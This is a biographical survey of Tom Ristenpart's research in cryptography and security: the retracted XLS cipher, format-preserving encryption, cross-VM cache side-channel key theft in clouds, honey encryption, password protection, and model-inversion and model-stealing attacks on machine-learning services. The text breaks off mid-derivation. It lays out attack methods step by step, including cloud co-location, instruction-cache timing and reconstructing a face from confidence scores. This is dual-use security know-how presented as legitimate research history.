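# Tom Ristenpart: a career in cryptography and computer security

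## Education and doctoral research, 2003 to 2010

Thomas (Tom) Ristenpart is a computer security researcher whose work covers cryptography, cloud computing, passwords, the security of machine-learning models, and how people use technology to monitor or control their partners. He taught at the University of Wisconsin–Madison from January 2011 until 2015, when he moved to Cornell Tech, Cornell University's campus in New York City. Since January 2026 he has been a professor at the University of Toronto, on leave from Cornell.

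Ristenpart (2022) lists in his curriculum vitae a bachelor's degree in computer science and engineering from UC Davis in 2003, a master's there in 2005 under Matt Bishop, and a doctorate from UC San Diego in November 2010 under the cryptographer Mihir Bellare. His San Diego department gave him its dissertation award in 2011. He also travelled to work with future co-authors. He recalls in a short biography from his Wisconsin years that he visited Bellare and Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at UC Davis, in Chiang Mai, Thailand, in 2006 and 2007. On one trip he drove a moped through the city with his adviser on the back, looking for electricity during a brownout so that they could meet a deadline. He spent the summer of 2007 with Tadayoshi Kohno at the University of Washington and the spring of 2008 with Thomas Shrimpton at the University of Lugano.

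### Encryption, hashing and proof

Encryption turns a readable message into a ciphertext that only the holder of a secret key can turn back. Mennink (2024), in *Security of Encryption Modes and an Exposition of Proof Techniques*, describes the usual setting, in which Alice and Bob share a key and talk over a public channel while Eve tries to exploit or disturb what they send. Alice and Bob want confidentiality, so that Eve learns nothing about the data, and authenticity, so that she cannot manipulate it. A threat model is a description of who Eve is, what she can do and what she wants.

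Most practical encryption rests on a block cipher such as AES, which scrambles 128 bits at a time using a key. Nobody has proved AES secure, so cryptographers assume it is and prove that anyone who broke a larger scheme built on it could also break AES. This approach is called provable security, and it always depends on a stated definition of "breaking". In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes say such proofs have some use in design, because an obstacle in a proof can point to a possible attack. They also warn that changing a scheme only to make a proof work can expose it to threats the proof doesn't cover.

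Ristenpart's first papers with Bellare were about hash functions, which turn an input of any length into a short, fixed-length fingerprint. Typical designs cut the input into blocks and feed them one after another through a small compression function. It should be hard to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Programmers also use hash functions as keyed functions and in place of random functions, which requires other properties. Older chaining methods did not preserve all of these properties, even when the compression function had them. In 2006 Bellare and Ristenpart proposed a method that did, by adding a specially arranged final step to the chain. Ristenpart counts three of his hash papers among the work that analysts used during the competition for SHA-3, the hash standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

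### The 2007 cipher and its retraction

Many ciphers built from AES can encrypt only messages that are a whole number of blocks long. A disk sector or database field may not fill its last block, and padding it would make it longer. In *How to Enrich the Message Space of a Cipher*, Ristenpart and Rogaway (2007) proposed XLS, a generic method that extends such a cipher to messages with leftover bits, using two more block-cipher calls.

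XLS splits a 255-bit message, one bit short of two AES blocks, into P, the first 128 bits, and Q, the last 127. It enciphers P, flips one bit of the result, and mixes the other 127 bits with Q using exclusive-or and a one-place rotation. It then enciphers the resulting first 128 bits with a second cipher, repeats the flip and mix, and enciphers the first 128 bits one last time. The two parts of the output, C and D, are as long as P and Q respectively.

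Ristenpart and Rogaway claimed that XLS was a "strong pseudorandom permutation" if its component ciphers were. The definition imagines an attacker facing a sealed box that contains either the keyed cipher or a random reshuffling of all strings of the same length. The attacker may ask for encryptions and decryptions and must guess which box it is. The attacker's advantage is the difference between the chance of answering "cipher" when it is the cipher and the chance of answering "cipher" when it is not. For an attacker who makes $q$ queries, with blocks of $n$ bits, their theorem capped the advantage at

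$$\text{(advantage against the two component ciphers)} + \frac{14q^2}{2^n}.$$

With three queries and 128-bit blocks the last term is about $2^{-121}$, which is nothing.

The claim stood for seven years. On 23 August 2014 Mridul Nandi of the Indian Statistical Institute presented an attack at a workshop in Santa Barbara, under the title *Insecurity on XLS and Forging Algorithm on the Mode COPA* (2014). The published version, by Nandi (2014), in *XLS is Not a Strong Pseudorandom Permutation*, needs three queries and has an advantage of about one half. It works like this:

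1. The attacker asks for the encryption of some P₁ and Q₁ and receives C₁ and D₁.
2. The attacker keeps C₁, changes D₁ by a fixed amount, and asks for the decryption, receiving P₂ and Q₂.
3. The attacker asks for the encryption of P₂ together with a Q₃ calculated from Q₁ and Q₂.

The calculation forces 127 of the 128 bits entering the middle cipher to match those of the first query. The remaining bit matches half the time. When it does, the middle cipher repeats its earlier output, and the attacker can predict that D₃ is the exclusive-or of Q₁, Q₃ and D₁. A random reshuffling would match that prediction about once in $2^{127}$ tries.

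This attack exposes a false step in Claim 7 of the proof, where Ristenpart and Rogaway bound the chance that two queries send the same input to the middle cipher. For two encryptions with different first blocks, they treat the hidden values from the opening cipher call as independent and random. But Nandi's P₂ comes from a decryption that shares C₁ with the first query, so the attacker can work out the difference between its hidden value and that of P₁. Bristol Cryptography Blog's *Study group attack on XLS* (2014) remarked that Nandi had not identified a wrong assertion in the proof, and a later comment on the post notes that Ristenpart and Rogaway's retraction notice locates the flaw. They added the notice to the online version of their paper on 27 February 2015, six months after the workshop, and both men's publication lists mark the paper as retracted.

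Small changes to XLS would not have made it secure. Nandi replaced the mixing step with arbitrary invertible linear functions and still found attacks with an advantage of at least one quarter. The following year, in *On the Optimality of Non-Linear Computations of Length-Preserving Encryption Schemes* (2015), Nandi proved that a broad class of such schemes needs at least four cipher calls to encrypt two full blocks. XLS had used three for an input one bit shorter.

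Telling a cipher from a random reshuffling does not reveal anyone's message, and the attacker's advantage shrinks quickly when fewer bits are left over. The attack also needs a decryption, so it does not refute Ristenpart and Rogaway's weaker claim about attackers who can only encrypt. But at least six teams had built XLS into their entries for CAESAR, a competition for authenticated encryption. Nandi extended the attack to one of these designs, COPA, and showed how to forge a message after about $2^{n/3}$ queries, though the best known method for the accompanying computation took at least $2^{n/2}$ steps.

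### Encrypting a card number as a card number

XLS could not encipher messages shorter than a block, and Ristenpart and Rogaway wrote in 2007 that they did not know how to encipher a 32-bit string with AES both efficiently and with a satisfactory security bound. The same problem arises commercially with 16-digit card numbers, which carry about 53 bits of information. Ordinary encryption turns a card number into a 128-bit block, which does not fit a database column or an old payment program that expects 16 digits. In 2009 Bellare, Ristenpart, Rogaway and Till Stegers published "Format-Preserving Encryption", which gave general definitions and methods for encrypting data while keeping its format.

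Their main tool was the Feistel network, a much older construction that they adapted to sets of any size, such as the set of 16-digit card numbers.

1. Split it into two halves, 41111111 and 11111111.
2. Feed the right half, the round number and the secret key through AES, and reduce the result to eight digits. Say that this gives 73920458.
3. Add those digits to the left half and drop any carry past the eighth digit. The sum is 15031569.
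4. Swap the halves, so that the number now reads 11111111 15031569.
5. Repeat for several more rounds. The version that NIST later adopted uses ten.

Someone with the key can decrypt by running the rounds backwards, subtracting where encryption added. Every round is reversible whatever AES produces, so two different card numbers never encrypt to the same number.

Real card numbers must also end in a checksum digit, so only a tenth of 16-digit strings are valid. The 2009 paper's general method is to number the valid strings from zero, encipher a string's number, and output the string at the resulting number. For cards, this amounts to enciphering the first 15 digits and recomputing the last.

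Encrypting values from a small set has a weakness that more AES calls cannot fix. If a shop leaves the first six and last four digits of a card number readable, the middle digits have only a million possible values, and identical middle digits would encrypt to the same result throughout the database. Format-preserving schemes therefore accept a "tweak", a public extra input such as the visible digits, which changes the encryption from one card to the next.

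Bellare, Rogaway and Terence Spies turned these ideas into FFX, a proposal they sent to NIST in 2010. Ristenpart was not a co-author, but he describes FFX as based on the 2009 paper and says that companies deploy it widely. NIST issued its standard, Special Publication 800-38G, in 2016 with two methods: FF1, which descends from FFX, and FF3, which came from a rival proposal. In 2017 F. Betül Durak and Serge Vaudenay broke FF3 on small sets, and NIST advised against its use. NIST tried to repair FF3 in a draft revision in 2019. After further attacks, it dropped FF3 in a second draft in February 2025 and kept FF1, with a minimum of one million possible inputs.

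### Lost laptops and repeated random numbers

In 2008, Ristenpart built Adeona with Kohno, Gabriel Maganis and Arvind Krishnamurthy to track stolen laptops without letting the tracking service follow their owners. The laptop regularly encrypted its location and stored the result on a public network under an index that looked random. Only the owner could regenerate the indexes and keys. The laptop erased each key after use, so a thief who searched it could not learn where the owner had been. Ristenpart reports more than 113,000 downloads.

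His work on hedged encryption also started from an ordinary event, a user returning a virtual machine to an earlier saved state. A virtual machine is a computer made in software that shares one physical machine with others. Its user can save a snapshot of its entire state and restore it later, for instance to undo a virus infection. The snapshot includes the random numbers that the machine has gathered but not yet used, so restoring it twice may make the machine use the same numbers twice.

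In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the owner of the matching private key can decrypt it. Each message needs fresh randomness. In some common schemes, a random number produces a mask that hides the message. If the sender reuses the number, the masks are identical, and an eavesdropper can combine the ciphertexts to cancel the mask and learn how the messages relate. Bellare, Ristenpart and five colleagues proposed a hedge against this in 2009. In its simplest form, the sender hashes the random number together with the message and the public key, then uses the result in place of the random number. Security is unaffected when the randomness is good, and different messages still get different masks if it repeats.

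Even with the hedge, encrypting the same message with the same random number gives the same ciphertext, which an eavesdropper can notice. An attacker who knows the random number and can guess the message can also confirm the guess with a trial encryption. The 2009 guarantee therefore holds only when the message and the randomness, taken together, are hard to predict.

Ristenpart and Scott Yilek showed in 2010 that the danger was real. One of their targets was DSA, a signature method that web servers could use to prove their identity. DSA computes a signature from a private key $x$, a message hash $h$ and a random number $k$:

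$$s = k^{-1}(h + xr) \pmod p,$$

where $p$ is a public prime and $r$ is a public value that depends on $k$. If a reset makes the server sign two messages with the same $k$, then $r$ is the same too, and an eavesdropper can compute $k = (h_1-h_2)/(s_1-s_2)$ and from it $x$. With $x$ the eavesdropper can impersonate the server. They also found web browsers that reused secrets after a reset, and Ristenpart notes that developers at Mozilla and Google acknowledged the vulnerabilities.

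### "Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud"

By 2009 Amazon was renting out virtual machines by the hour through its EC2 service, and it ran several customers' virtual machines on each physical computer. Software kept customers out of one another's memory, but they still shared a processor cache, a disk and a network connection. Sharing hardware can leak information, for example through timing, and security researchers call such a leak a side channel. Ristenpart, Eran Tromer, Hovav Shacham and Stefan Savage asked whether an attacker could get onto the same physical machine as a chosen victim and then learn something about the victim. They assumed that Amazon could be trusted and that the attacker was an ordinary paying customer.

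They first mapped the service by launching virtual machines of every size in every zone, Amazon's term for a separate group of data centres, and recording their internal network addresses. These fell into distinct ranges by zone and size. A name lookup from inside EC2 also translated a hosted website's public address into its internal one, so an attacker could use the map to work out which zone and size of machine to order.

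Next they needed a way to tell whether their virtual machine was on the same physical machine as the target. Every physical machine ran a management system with its own address, which appeared as a stop on the network route to any customer's virtual machine there. If the attacker's virtual machine and the target showed the same address at that stop, they shared hardware. Very short round-trip times and nearly consecutive internal addresses also suggested shared hardware. To validate the address check, the researchers had pairs of their own virtual machines send signals through the shared hard disk. One either used the disk heavily or left it idle, while the other timed its own reads. The tests showed that the address check had effectively no false positives.

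In a brute-force trial, the researchers launched 1,785 probes over several weeks and got one beside 141 of 1,686 target web servers, or 8.4 per cent. Amazon tended to place machines launched at about the same time near one another, so launching 20 or so probes shortly after a target started put one beside it about 40 per cent of the time. A small machine cost ten cents an hour, so an attempt cost a few dollars. To get the timing right, an attacker could wait for a victim to restart, or flood a website with traffic so that it automatically started more machines.

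An attacker who shared a physical machine with a victim could learn only a modest amount. By timing their own use of the processor cache, the researchers could estimate how busy a neighbouring web server was. They also detected the timing of keystrokes, which can help in guessing a password, but only on a quiet laboratory machine, not on EC2. They thought hiding the network layout would only slow attackers down, and recommended that Amazon let cautious customers pay for a physical machine to themselves.

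The paper's lasting contribution was the placement attack, which addressed a worry about shared hardware by measuring the price and success rate of exploiting it. ACM SIGSAC lists the paper as one of two winners of the ACM CCS Test-of-Time Award for 2019, ten years after it appeared at that conference. In 2012, Ristenpart and other colleagues stole a cryptographic key from another user of the same hardware in a laboratory setting, which the earlier paper had not done.

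## Wisconsin and after: shared clouds and passwords

Ristenpart was an assistant professor of computer sciences at Wisconsin until May 2015. The early-career honours he lists from this period are a CAREER award from the US National Science Foundation in 2013 and a Sloan Research Fellowship in 2015. He worked on cloud security with his Wisconsin colleague Michael Swift and with Michael Reiter of the University of North Carolina. Ari Juels, who moved from RSA Laboratories to Cornell Tech in these years, worked with him on both cloud security and passwords, and the student Rahul Chatterjee co-wrote much of the password research. Ristenpart also began studying the privacy of machine-learning models at Wisconsin, starting with software that sets doses of the drug warfarin.

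### Stealing a key through a shared cache

In *Cross-VM Side Channels and Their Use to Extract Private Keys* (2012), Zhang, Juels, Reiter and Ristenpart went beyond the 2009 study of Amazon's cloud by recovering a decryption key from a neighbouring virtual machine.

They used the instruction cache, a small, fast memory in each processor core that holds recently run program code.

1. The attacker's virtual machine fills the cache with its own instructions.
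2. The victim runs on the same core, and its code pushes out some of the attacker's.
3. The attacker runs again and times how long each of the cache's 64 sections takes to refill. A slow section is one that the victim used.

These timings show which code the victim ran, and in some programs that is enough to reveal a key. The target was libgcrypt, a widely used cryptographic library, which decrypted by raising a number to a secret power. It went through the binary digits of the secret exponent, squaring at every digit and also multiplying when the digit was 1, so anyone who learned the order of these operations could work out the exponent. For the exponent 13, or 1101 in binary, the order is square, multiply, square, multiply, square, square, multiply.

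The attacker had to look often enough to see each operation. Xen, the software that managed the virtual machines, normally let one run for 30 milliseconds before switching. The whole calculation took about 200 milliseconds, so the attacker could have looked fewer than ten times. But Xen gave priority to any virtual processor that received an interrupt. The attacker had two virtual processors, so one could keep interrupting the other, which then took the core back from the victim about every 16 microseconds.

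Each look gave a noisy set of timings. Using a similar machine under their control, the team trained a classifier to label each set as a square, a multiplication or a "reduction", a step that follows each of the other two. It labelled 91 per cent of squares and 92 per cent of multiplications correctly. One operation usually lasted for several looks, so the team could use a statistical model of the possible sequences of operations to correct a stray "multiply" in a run of squares.

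The victim also moved between cores, so the attacker recovered the sequence in fragments. A random key produces about two squarings for every multiplication, and the team threw away fragments whose ratio was far from this. They lined up the rest by their overlaps, much as biologists assemble DNA sequences, and settled disagreements by majority vote.

After six hours and 300 million observations, the attacker had about 1,000 fragments, of which 330 were long enough to use. Together, these revealed all but a few uncertain parts of the 457-bit exponent, leaving 9,862 candidates to try. Under a stricter Xen setting, collecting the data took 45 hours and left 6,615 candidates.

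The laboratory set-up favoured the attacker. The victim decrypted with the same key over and over, and other work kept the machine's four cores busy, so the attacker and victim often had to share a core. The attacker also knew exactly what software the victim was running. But the attack was the first demonstration that one virtual machine could take a key from another on a multi-core processor, which researchers had doubted was possible. ACM SIGSAC lists the paper as a 2022 winner of the CCS Test-of-Time Award.

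### A defence, and attacks on real clouds

The attack depended on interrupting the victim every few microseconds. In *Scheduler-based Defenses against Cross-VM Side-channels*, Varadarajan, Ristenpart and Swift (2014) tested a simple way to prevent that, using a setting Xen's developers had added to improve performance. The setting guaranteed each virtual processor a minimum time to run before another could interrupt it.

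Without the guarantee, an attacker interrupted a typical decryption calculation 19,940 times. A guarantee of a tenth of a millisecond cut this to 155, and one of five milliseconds cut it to four. Even with the shortest guarantee, the victim processed at least four bits of the key between the attacker's observations, whereas the 2012 attack needed to observe each operation several times.

The slowdown depended on how Xen assigned programs to cores. When the researchers fixed an interactive program to the same core as a heavy calculation, the five-millisecond guarantee made its slow responses about five times slower. When they let Xen spread programs across cores as usual, the average increase was 4 per cent.

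The guarantee does not protect a program that gives up the processor early, so Varadarajan and colleagues added a step that cleans the core's cache in those cases. An attacker can still observe operations that last longer than the guaranteed time. The defence also covers only the hardware belonging to a single core, not the larger cache that all of a processor's cores share.

Attacks on commercial clouds used that larger cache. In *Cross-Tenant Side-Channel Attacks in PaaS Clouds*, Zhang, Juels and colleagues (2014) studied services that run several customers' programs on one operating system, where the programs may share a copy of the same code. The attacker removes that code from the cache, waits, and times how long it takes to load again. If it loads quickly, another customer has just run it. The four researchers used this method to count the different items in a shopping cart, take over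 an account by predicting the random number in a password-reset link, and break a single sign-on system. They attacked only victims they had set up themselves.

In October 2015, Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts (WPI, 2015) announced that its researchers had obtained an RSA key from a virtual machine in Amazon's public cloud. *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-Tenant Public Clouds* (Varadarajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) found that an attacker could also still place a virtual machine on the same computer as a chosen victim's, although changes at Amazon had defeated the network mapping used in 2009. The researchers devised new tests for shared hardware and tried launch strategies on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. The best strategies succeeded up to ten times as often as random placement among 1,000 computers would have.

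Cloud providers now generally prevent different customers from running on the same core at the same time, which blocks the 2012 method. In *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud*, Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) showed that attacks through the larger shared cache are practical on Google's Cloud Run service, though Amazon had dismissed such attacks as impractical in its security documentation. Once the researchers were on the same machine as a vulnerable signing program, they needed about 19 seconds to extract a median of 81 per cent of the bits of the secret random numbers behind its signatures.

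More recently VUSec, a security research group in Amsterdam, combined two processor flaws from 2018 to read another virtual machine's data on Google Cloud. *Rain* (2026) reports that obtaining a web server's private key took 15 hours on average. The researchers rented whole machines so that no other customer was at risk. Google paid them a bounty of more than $150,000, and CyberScoop reports that Google and Amazon have patched the exploit. The attack relies on processors running instructions before determining whether they are needed, so it supports the general worry about shared hardware more than the specific method of 2012.

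### New kinds of encryption

Cloud storage companies save space by keeping one copy of a file that many customers upload, but ordinary encryption makes identical files look different. In 2013 Bellare, Sriram Keelveedhi and Ristenpart analysed schemes that derive the key from the file itself, so that identical files encrypt identically. If a file is predictable, an attacker can guess its contents, encrypt the guess and check whether the results match. The three researchers' DupLESS system counters this by requiring help from a key server that limits requests. In the same year Ristenpart and others introduced format-transforming encryption, whose output matches any pattern the user chooses. Tor, an anonymity network, adopted it because it can make Tor traffic look like ordinary web browsing to a censor's filters. In 2015 Ristenpart and colleagues showed that a determined censor could still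 reliably detect the disguised traffic.

Honey encryption, which Juels and Ristenpart published in 2014, deals with weak passwords. Someone who steals a password-protected file can try passwords on it without limit. A wrong password normally produces gibberish, so the attacker can recognize the right one when it produces something sensible, such as a valid card number. The search is often short, since almost 1 per cent of users choose the most common password.

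Juels and Ristenpart made wrong passwords produce sensible results too. Tyagi, Wang and colleagues call the distribution-transforming encoder the core innovation. It translates messages into bit strings called seeds, and each message gets seeds in proportion to how common it is. The user's software picks one of the message's seeds at random and encrypts that seed. Every string of the right length is a seed for some message, so every password decrypts to a message.

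Suppose a clinic encrypts a patient's blood group, and that half its patients are group O, three eighths are A and one eighth are B. With three-bit seeds, O gets the four from 000 to 011, A gets 100, 101 and 110, and B gets 111. To encrypt "A", the software picks 101. It turns the password "sunshine" into three bits, say 011, and combines them with the seed by exclusive-or, which gives the ciphertext 110. An attacker who tries several passwords might see this:

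| Password tried | Bits from the password | Seed | Blood group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123456 | 001 | 111 | B |
| password | 100 | 010 | O |
| qwerty | 000 | 110 | A |
| sunshine | 011 | 101 | A |

Nothing marks the last row as the correct one. The attacker could guess "O" without any password and be right half the time, so the method is most useful for messages that are hard to guess. For card numbers, Juels and Ristenpart proved that an attacker who tries every password is only slightly more likely to succeed than one who guesses the user's password in one try.

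This works only if the designer knows how common each message is. Messages that people choose, unlike card numbers, are not easy to model. In 2015 Chatterjee, Joseph Bonneau, Juels and Ristenpart applied the idea to password vaults, which hold all of a person's passwords under one master password. The next year Maximilian Golla and colleagues showed that the decoy vaults differed enough from real ones for an attacker to rank the candidates and find the real vault much sooner than by chance.

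Outside information also weakens the protection. An attacker who has a receipt with the last four digits of a card can reject all but about one in 10,000 decoys. In *Honey Encryption Beyond Message Recovery Security*, Jaeger, Ristenpart and Tang (2016) proved more generally that an attacker with unlimited computing power and a few encryptions of known messages can always recover the message. Honey encryption also has a practical drawback for honest users, who get believable false data instead of an error message if they mistype the password.

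### Protecting stolen password databases

Websites usually store a hash of each password. A thief who copies the database can hash guesses and compare them, again without limit. Pythia, which Adam Everspaugh, Chatterjee, Samuel Scott, Juels and Ristenpart presented in 2015, is a separate service whose help the website needs for every check. The website stores the value

$$F_k(t,m)=e\big(H_1(t),H_2(m)\big)^k,$$

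where $t$ identifies the account, $m$ is the password, $k$ is Pythia's secret key, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ are hash functions. The function $e$, called a pairing, has the useful property that $e(a,b^r)=e(a,b)^r$.

To check a password, the website picks a random number $r$ and sends Pythia $t$ and $H_2(m)^r$. Pythia returns $F_k(t,m)^r$, and the website removes the $r$ and compares the result with the stored value. Pythia's operator can see which account a request is for and block requests after too many attempts, but $r$ hides the password.

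After a thief copies a website's database, Pythia can replace its key $k$ with a new key $k'$ and send the website the ratio $k'/k$. The website raises every stored value to that power, which updates the whole database without anyone logging in. Once Pythia has deleted the old key, the thief can't use the copy to guess passwords. A thief who steals both the database and the current key can still guess passwords offline.

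### Correcting typing errors

Chatterjee, Juels, Ristenpart and two colleagues asked in 2016 whether a website could safely accept a password with a small typing error. They studied these errors with paid online participants, then measured real logins at the file-storage company Dropbox, recording how often certain errors occurred but not the passwords. Almost 10 per cent of failed attempts came from a handful of easily corrected mistakes, such as leaving caps lock on, getting the case of the first letter wrong or adding a character at the end. Correcting a few of these would have let in another 3 per cent of users.

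A website that stores only password hashes cannot tell whether a wrong password is close to the right one, but it can undo common typing mistakes one at a time and hash each result. If someone types "sUNSHINE7", the server also tries "Sunshine7". The stored hashes stay the same, so correcting typos gives no extra help to a thief who copies them.

Correcting mistyped passwords can help an attacker who guesses through the login page, because a server that tries three corrections lets one guess test four passwords. The researchers showed that the server can avoid any loss of security by skipping some corrections. Suppose the site allows ten guesses and the tenth most popular password belongs to 0.1 per cent of users. The server tries corrections only if the typed password and its corrected versions together belong to no more than 0.1 per cent of users. Each guess then tests either a single password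 or a group no more common than the tenth most popular password, so ten guesses can't break into more accounts than they could without corrections. The proof assumes that the server knows how popular each password is, but a real site has to estimate this from leaked lists.

Ristenpart says the study led Dropbox to add a caps-lock indicator to its login page. The indicator helps with one of the most common errors without accepting any wrong passwords. In 2017 he and others released TypTop, open-source software that learns the errors each user tends to make.

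### Checking for leaked passwords

Because people reuse passwords, attackers also try those leaked from one website on other sites. Services such as Have I Been Pwned and Google's Password Checkup let users check whether their passwords have leaked. To avoid sending the password, the user's software sends the first part of a hash, receives all the leaked entries whose hashes begin the same way, and looks for a match itself.

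In 2019 Ristenpart, Chatterjee and colleagues showed that an attacker who sees even part of a hash can use it to rule out most wrong passwords. In some settings this made guessing attacks 12 times as effective. One of their remedies was to calculate the shared part from the username alone, so that it reveals nothing about the password. Ristenpart says the paper helped motivate changes to Google's service, which is part of Chrome.

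Checking only for exact matches misses people who change "sunshine7" to "sunshine8" after a leak. In another 2019 study, Ristenpart and colleagues trained a model of such changes on 1.4 billion leaked pairs of email addresses and passwords. In simulations, an attacker who knew one of a user's other passwords could break into more than 16 per cent of accounts within 1,000 guesses. Their follow-up system, "Might I Get Pwned" (2022), therefore also warns users whose passwords resemble leaked ones. Ristenpart helped build a service based on it at the internet company Cloudflare.

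## Privacy and theft of machine-learning models

Between 2014 and 2017, Ristenpart co-wrote four papers on the information a machine-learning model can reveal. A model is a function that turns facts about a case, called features, into a prediction. Its parameters are the numbers that determine the prediction. A training program sets them by fitting the model to past cases, called the training data. The training data may be confidential even when the model is public.

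### Guessing genes from a drug dose

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little leaves a patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, explain part of the difference, so medical researchers have built models that predict the dose from a patient's genes, age, height, weight and other details. They publish the models but often keep the patients' records private. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) asked whether an attacker could use such a model to infer a patient's genes from their dose, which they called model inversion.

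The attacker has the model and knows the patient's dose, some background facts, and how common each genetic variant is. A patient has one of three combinations of VKORC1 variants: A/A, A/G or G/G. The attacker completes the patient's record with each combination, runs the model on it, and compares the predicted dose with the real one. Suppose the model predicts 20 milligrams a week for A/A, 30 for A/G and 40 for G/G, and the patient takes 39. G/G fits best, and the attacker chooses it unless it is so rare that a combination with a less exact fit is more probable. If other facts are missing, the attacker tries their possible values too and adds up the probabilities for each combination.

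The researchers tested this on records that an international consortium had collected at 21 sites in nine countries. They trained a simple linear model on 2,644 patients and kept 853 others for comparison. Always guessing the most common VKORC1 combination would be right 36 per cent of the time. The attack was right up to 58 per cent of the time, about five percentage points less than a model trained directly to predict the gene. It failed on CYP2C9, where guessing the most common combination was right for 75 per cent of patients and a model trained directly to predict the gene did no better.

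They then tried a defence called differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no one person's record has much effect on the result. Formally, if two databases $D_1$ and $D_2$ differ in one person's record, a training procedure $K$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[K(D_1)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[K(D_2)\in S]$$

for every set $S$ of possible results. A small $\varepsilon$ means strong privacy. At $\varepsilon=1$ one record can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most 2.7, while at $\varepsilon=20$ the limit is about 485 million, which is hardly a limit.

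Noise at $\varepsilon=1$ cut the attack's advantage on VKORC1 to about five points. To test the effect of noise on patients, the team simulated a 90-day clinical trial in which patients started on the standard fixed dose, a dose from the ordinary model or a dose from a noisy one. At $\varepsilon=5$ or below, the noisy models raised the risk of death and other serious harm to as much as 1.26 times the risk under the fixed dose. They helped patients only at around $\varepsilon=20$ and above, where they gave little privacy. Since the fixed dose uses no personal information, a doctor who wanted strong privacy would have done better to use it than a noisy model.

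Ristenpart considered the study by Fredrikson and colleagues among the first to look closely at what differential privacy does in a clinical setting, according to the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *Researchers Search for New Ways to Balance Big Data and Privacy*. The study won a best-paper award at the USENIX Security conference in 2014 and a test-of-time award from the same conference in 2024.

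### Reconstructing a face

Trying every possible value works for a gene with three combinations, but not for a photograph with 10,304 pixels. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart solved this problem by using the confidence scores that many online services returned with their predictions. A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the model favours an answer. For example, a face-recognition service might receive a photograph and return "Alice, 0.93".

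The attacker knows Alice's name and wants to reconstruct an image of her face. The attack starts from a blank image and calculates how Alice's score would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. It adjusts all the pixels in the direction that raises the score, then repeats the process until the score stops improving. Programs also use this standard method, called gradient descent, to train neural networks, but here the parameters stay fixed and the image changes.

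The researchers trained three kinds of neural network on photographs of 40 people, using seven pictures of each. They reconstructed a face from the simplest network in 1.4 seconds on average. They showed each reconstruction to paid online workers beside five photographs and asked which person it was, or whether the person was missing. When the target was included, the photograph was one the network had not trained on. For the simplest network, the workers were right 75 per cent of the time, against just under 20 per cent for random guessing, and when the target was present they picked the right person up to 87 per cent of the time. Reconstructions from the more complex networks were blurrier, and workers identified them less accurately. The paper also reports a figure of nearly 95 per cent for "skilled" workers, but it defines these as people who got at least 75 per cent of their answers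 right, so the selection raises the number.

An attacker who cannot download the network has to estimate the effect of each pixel by sending in slightly altered images. Rounding the scores it returns makes this harder, because changing one pixel usually alters the score by much less than rounding does. When the researchers rounded scores to the nearest 0.05, the reconstruction was unrecognisable, and at 0.1 the attack produced no image at all. They had not tested attacks designed to overcome rounding, and rounding offers no protection against an attacker who has the network itself.

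The same paper described an attack on decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of questions. One tree, on the online service BigML, was built from a survey about how Americans like their steak, which also asked whether respondents had ever cheated on a partner. BigML let users download the tree along with the number of respondents who had followed each path. The attack combined these counts with a respondent's other answers. It identified about a dozen of the 332 respondents as cheaters, 21 per cent of those who had admitted cheating, with no false positives. On a larger survey about marriage and pornography, it again had no false positives but identified fewer than 1 per cent of the people who had said yes to the question it targeted.

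### The dispute over model inversion

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, objected in a 2016 essay that statistical inference of this kind need not breach anyone's privacy. Reza Shokri, Marco Stronati, Congzheng Song and Vitaly Shmatikov took up the objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). The link between the gene VKORC1 and warfarin dose is a fact about human biology, so anyone who learns it can guess a patient's version of the gene from the dose, even if that patient never took part in a study. They also pointed out that a reconstructed face is a sort of average of what a model associates with a label, not a photograph from the training data. Their own attack has the narrower aim of determining whether a particular record was in the training data.

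The warfarin results mostly support the critics. The attack was about three percentage points more accurate on VKORC1 for patients in the training data than for others. That difference persisted when the researchers divided the patients in other ways, so the model did leak something about the patients it was trained on. But most of the attack's 22-point gain over guessing would also have applied to a patient whose data was not used in training. The objection also helps explain the simulated deaths, because noise that hides the link between gene and dose from an attacker also hides it from a doctor, who needs it to choose the dose.

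The steak survey gave the opposite result. Fredrikson and colleagues trained new trees on half of the respondents and compared the attack's results on the two halves. Being in the training half raised the attack's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, by as much as 70 per cent. The published tree had nearly 200 paths for a few hundred respondents, so some paths described only one or two people, and the counts on those paths nearly amounted to individual answers.

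The question is harder to settle for faces, because a network has no label for people outside its training data, so there is nobody to compare with the people in it. The critics are right that the attack does not recover a training photograph. But each label in this experiment belonged to one person, and an average of one person's photographs is still a picture of that person, as the workers' answers confirm. If the label had been "woman", the resulting image would not have shown any particular person.

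*The Secret Revealer*, published in 2020, also cast doubt on how far the attack reached, describing earlier attempts to invert even simple neural networks as unconvincing. Its method first learns from public images what faces generally look like, then searches among realistic faces for one that fits the label. The method works on deeper networks, but some of the detail in the resulting face must come from the public images rather than the victim. The 2015 paper received a CCS test-of-time award in 2025.

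### Copying a model through its answers

By 2016 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML all offered prediction APIs, online interfaces that return a model's outputs without revealing the model. Some let customers charge others for each query. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang, Juels, Reiter and Ristenpart (2016) showed that a user could often copy the model from its outputs.

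The simplest case is logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no predictions. It gives each feature $x_i$ a weight $w_i$, adds a constant $\beta$, and converts the total into a confidence score $p$ between 0 and 1:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n+\beta)}}.$$

The conversion is easy to undo. Taking the logarithm of the odds gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n+\beta.$$

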